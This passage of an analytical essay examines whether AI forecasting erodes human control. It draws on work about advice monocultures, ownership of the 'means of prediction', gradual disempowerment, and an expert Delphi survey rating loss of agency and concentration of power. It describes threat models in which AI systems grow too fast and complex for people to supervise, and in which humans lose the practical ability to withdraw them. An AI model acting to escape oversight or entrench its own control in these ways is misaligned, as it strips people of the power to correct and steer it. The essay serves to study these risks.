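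Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno warn of a "monoculture of advice", an idea they take from a 2021 paper by Kleinberg and Raghavan. That paper showed that a shared algorithm can leave society worse off even if it makes each user more accurate. Whether this happens with language models depends on how many companies supply them, how similar their answers are, how differently people phrase their questions and how closely they follow the advice. Controlled studies of creative work have found that AI can improve one person's stories or ideas while making different people's work more alike, but this is weak evidence about forecasts. Weather forecasting is a closer parallel, because most AI weather models are trained on the same European reconstruction of past weather.

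Shared errors could also become harder to detect over time. Language models learn from what people write, and people increasingly use the models to write and make decisions. Developers can filter machine-written text out of the training data, but they can't recover what people would have thought without the models. Outcomes will eventually expose some shared errors, such as mistakes about where rivers will flood. But if many forecasts wrongly rate a sound bank as likely to fail, they may cause it to fail and then seem correct.

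### Control by the owners of prediction

Maximilian Kasy, an economist at Oxford, thinks that when people lose control to AI, the owners of the systems gain it. Jacobin's *Humanity Needs Democratic Control of AI*, a review of his book *The Means of Prediction*, explains that he borrows from Karl Marx, who held that power belongs to whoever controls the means of production. Kasy's "means of prediction" are data, computing infrastructure, technical expertise and energy. Whoever controls these decides what an AI system will predict and for what purpose. Social media companies, for example, choose to predict which advertisements will get the most clicks because clicks bring in money, and that choice affects their users.

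Kasy wants democratic control of these resources, which is the right remedy if the owners' goals are the main problem. But if competition is the main problem, new owners would face the same pressures as the old ones. A publicly owned electricity trader that paid for careful checks could still lose its business to a private one that didn't. Kulveit and colleagues accept that AI may concentrate power in a few hands, but they doubt that those few could keep it once their AI systems became too fast and complex to supervise. They cite the English landed aristocracy, which was powerful when the industrial revolution began but lost power to entrepreneurs.

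Amsterdam's welfare model gives some support to both sides. According to Jacobin, Kasy sees harmful results as the predictable product of who controls the technology, not as accidents. Yet Amsterdam's model was biased even though the city owned it and set out to make it fair. Public ownership did make the project easier to stop, because the city had no investors to satisfy.

In *The Prediction Society* (2025), the legal scholars Yuki Matsumi and Daniel Solove argue that predictions shift control over individuals' futures from the individuals themselves to the institutions that make the predictions. Solove explains on the blog of his training company, TeachPrivacy, that algorithms extrapolate from patterns in past data. They therefore treat a person's unexpected change of course as noise. A borrower who has sorted out her finances may get the same score as borrowers with the same past record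 who haven't.

Solove's post also describes a lawsuit over the insurer UnitedHealthcare's predictions of how much nursing care elderly patients would need. Patients who had spent three days in hospital were typically entitled to up to 100 days in a nursing home. According to the lawsuit and a press investigation, they rarely stayed more than 14 days before the company refused further payment. These accusations are unproven, but if they are true, the forecasts could come to look accurate, because patients who can't pay will go home early and the records will show short stays.

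Bail judges and lenders made such predictions long before they had algorithms, but a shared algorithm can reduce the chance of getting a different answer from another judge or lender. Suppose ten lenders each wrongly reject 10% of reliable borrowers. If their mistakes are independent, almost every reliable borrower can get a loan by applying elsewhere. If all ten use the same score, one reliable borrower in ten can't get a loan from any of them.

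### Forecasts as a means of public control

All these worries may underestimate how well people can delegate without losing control. Patients rely on doctors, passengers on pilots and voters on representatives, and modern societies would be impossible without such arrangements. People stay in charge because they can take the job back. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) examine how AI might permanently end human control, but they note that delegation alone doesn't do so, because people may still have effective decision rights, a replacement for the system and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

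Delegating can increase control. Chin and colleagues point out that people can lose control at a lower level without losing it at a higher one. A mayor who doesn't understand how her flood model works may protect her town better than any of her predecessors, because she can spend her time on shelters and roads.

Cheap forecasts are also available to people who never had any. Governments and large companies have long employed forecasters, while their critics had to accept the official figures or guess. If forecasts cost a few dollars each, a tenants' association could check a developer's promises about rents. A small charity could have tested the Ministry of Justice's forecast for its probation reform. Despite their worries, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno agree that AI advice can bring expertise to people who can't afford professionals and show them options they would not have considered.

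Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, has proposed a version of this idea in which AI predicts the consequences of each choice and people choose among them. Suppose the river town can build a flood wall or move its 60 lowest houses. A system forecasts that the wall would reduce the chance of flooded homes over the next 20 years from 40% to 10%, at a cost of 3,000 dollars per household. Moving the houses would reduce it to 15% and cost 2,000 dollars per household. Residents who accept these figures can still vote differently, because some care more than others about keeping the neighbourhood together. The residents make the decision, whereas under futarchy the market price would determine it. They also spend less of the meeting arguing about hydrology, an argument the best-funded expert might have won.

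Kulveit and colleagues themselves recommend investing in forecasting tools, including conditional prediction markets, so that people can see where they are heading and change course. This is consistent with their fear of a society that no longer needs people, since good forecasts could warn of it.

This hopeful case is convincing as long as people can still afford to take the job back. Suppose replacing a forecasting system would cost the town $1 million in the first year, while its former forecasters still live nearby, and $20 million ten years later, after they have retired. If the system was going to do $2 million worth of damage, the town would replace it in the first year but put up with the damage ten years later. The town would still have the legal right to withdraw the system, but it would use that right only to prevent much greater damage.

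The public also needs its own independent forecasts. If the tenants' association and the developer consult copies of the same model, their agreement is weak evidence that the forecast is right. In Alexander's version, someone also has to be able to add a plan or a harm that the system left out.

Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno argue that people can question a doctor or lawyer and hold them responsible, while a language model has no professional duties and its users have no recourse. This slightly overstates how accountable doctors and lawyers are, since few clients can challenge the substance of their advice. Changes in the law could also narrow the gap. European judges have already ruled that a credit agency's score can count as a decision in its own right, and legislatures could make AI companies liable for bad advice.

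### What 272 experts thought

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late 2025 study in which 272 experts assessed 24 risks over the next five years. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. One of the risks was loss of human agency and autonomy, which covers people handing key decisions to AI systems and AI systems making decisions that reduce human control. Experts rated a risk's severity only if they claimed expertise in it, and 127 did so for this risk.

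The experts gave all 24 risks at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even if governments and companies take pragmatic steps to prevent it. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than 100 billion dollars in losses, or comparable harm to things like democracy and human rights. Loss of agency was not among the five risks with the highest expected severity, but the concentration of power in the hands of those who own or control AI was. It had an estimated 18% chance of causing a catastrophe under current practices and 11% with pragmatic steps. Nearly a quarter of all the experts named it as one of their top three concerns.

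The experts therefore seem more worried about Kasy's problem than about the one Kulveit and colleagues describe. But a five-year limit makes a gradual process look less serious than a fast one. The two problems can also occur together. One expert imagined people delegating so much to the tools of two leading AI companies that their critical thinking declined while the companies' influence grew.

The ratings are also a poor measure of collective control. The severity scale had columns for deaths, money, rights and democratic norms, but none for people's ability to steer their institutions. An expert who expected that ability to disappear slowly by 2060 could reasonably have given a low rating. The experts' comments show that they had different harms in mind. One cited suicides linked to emotional reliance on chatbots, while another was thinking of gradual disempowerment and put the chance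 of catastrophe at 10%, or 5% with pragmatic steps.

Saeri and colleagues warn against reading the percentages as reliable forecasts. The participants were specialists in AI risk without a tested record of prediction, and such specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. People who agree to take such a survey may also be more worried than their colleagues. The researchers invited 826 people, directly or through other participants, and 20% completed the survey.

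The 127 experts' opinions are also not independent. The experts read each other's comments between rounds, and many have probably read the same papers. Saeri and colleagues draw on *Gradual Disempowerment* to explain why some risks would persist despite precautions. If that paper's argument contains a mistake, many of the experts may share it, much as the ten agencies using copies of one model would share its errors.

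A survey of this kind can show that informed people take the loss of human agency seriously, and roughly how they rank it against other near-term risks, but not that the loss is under way. Showing that would take measurements. Kulveit and colleagues suggest several, such as the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, the amount of money these systems spend without supervision, and the complexity of new laws. The first would be hard to measure because, as in Dane County, records of how often people agree with a system can overstate its influence.
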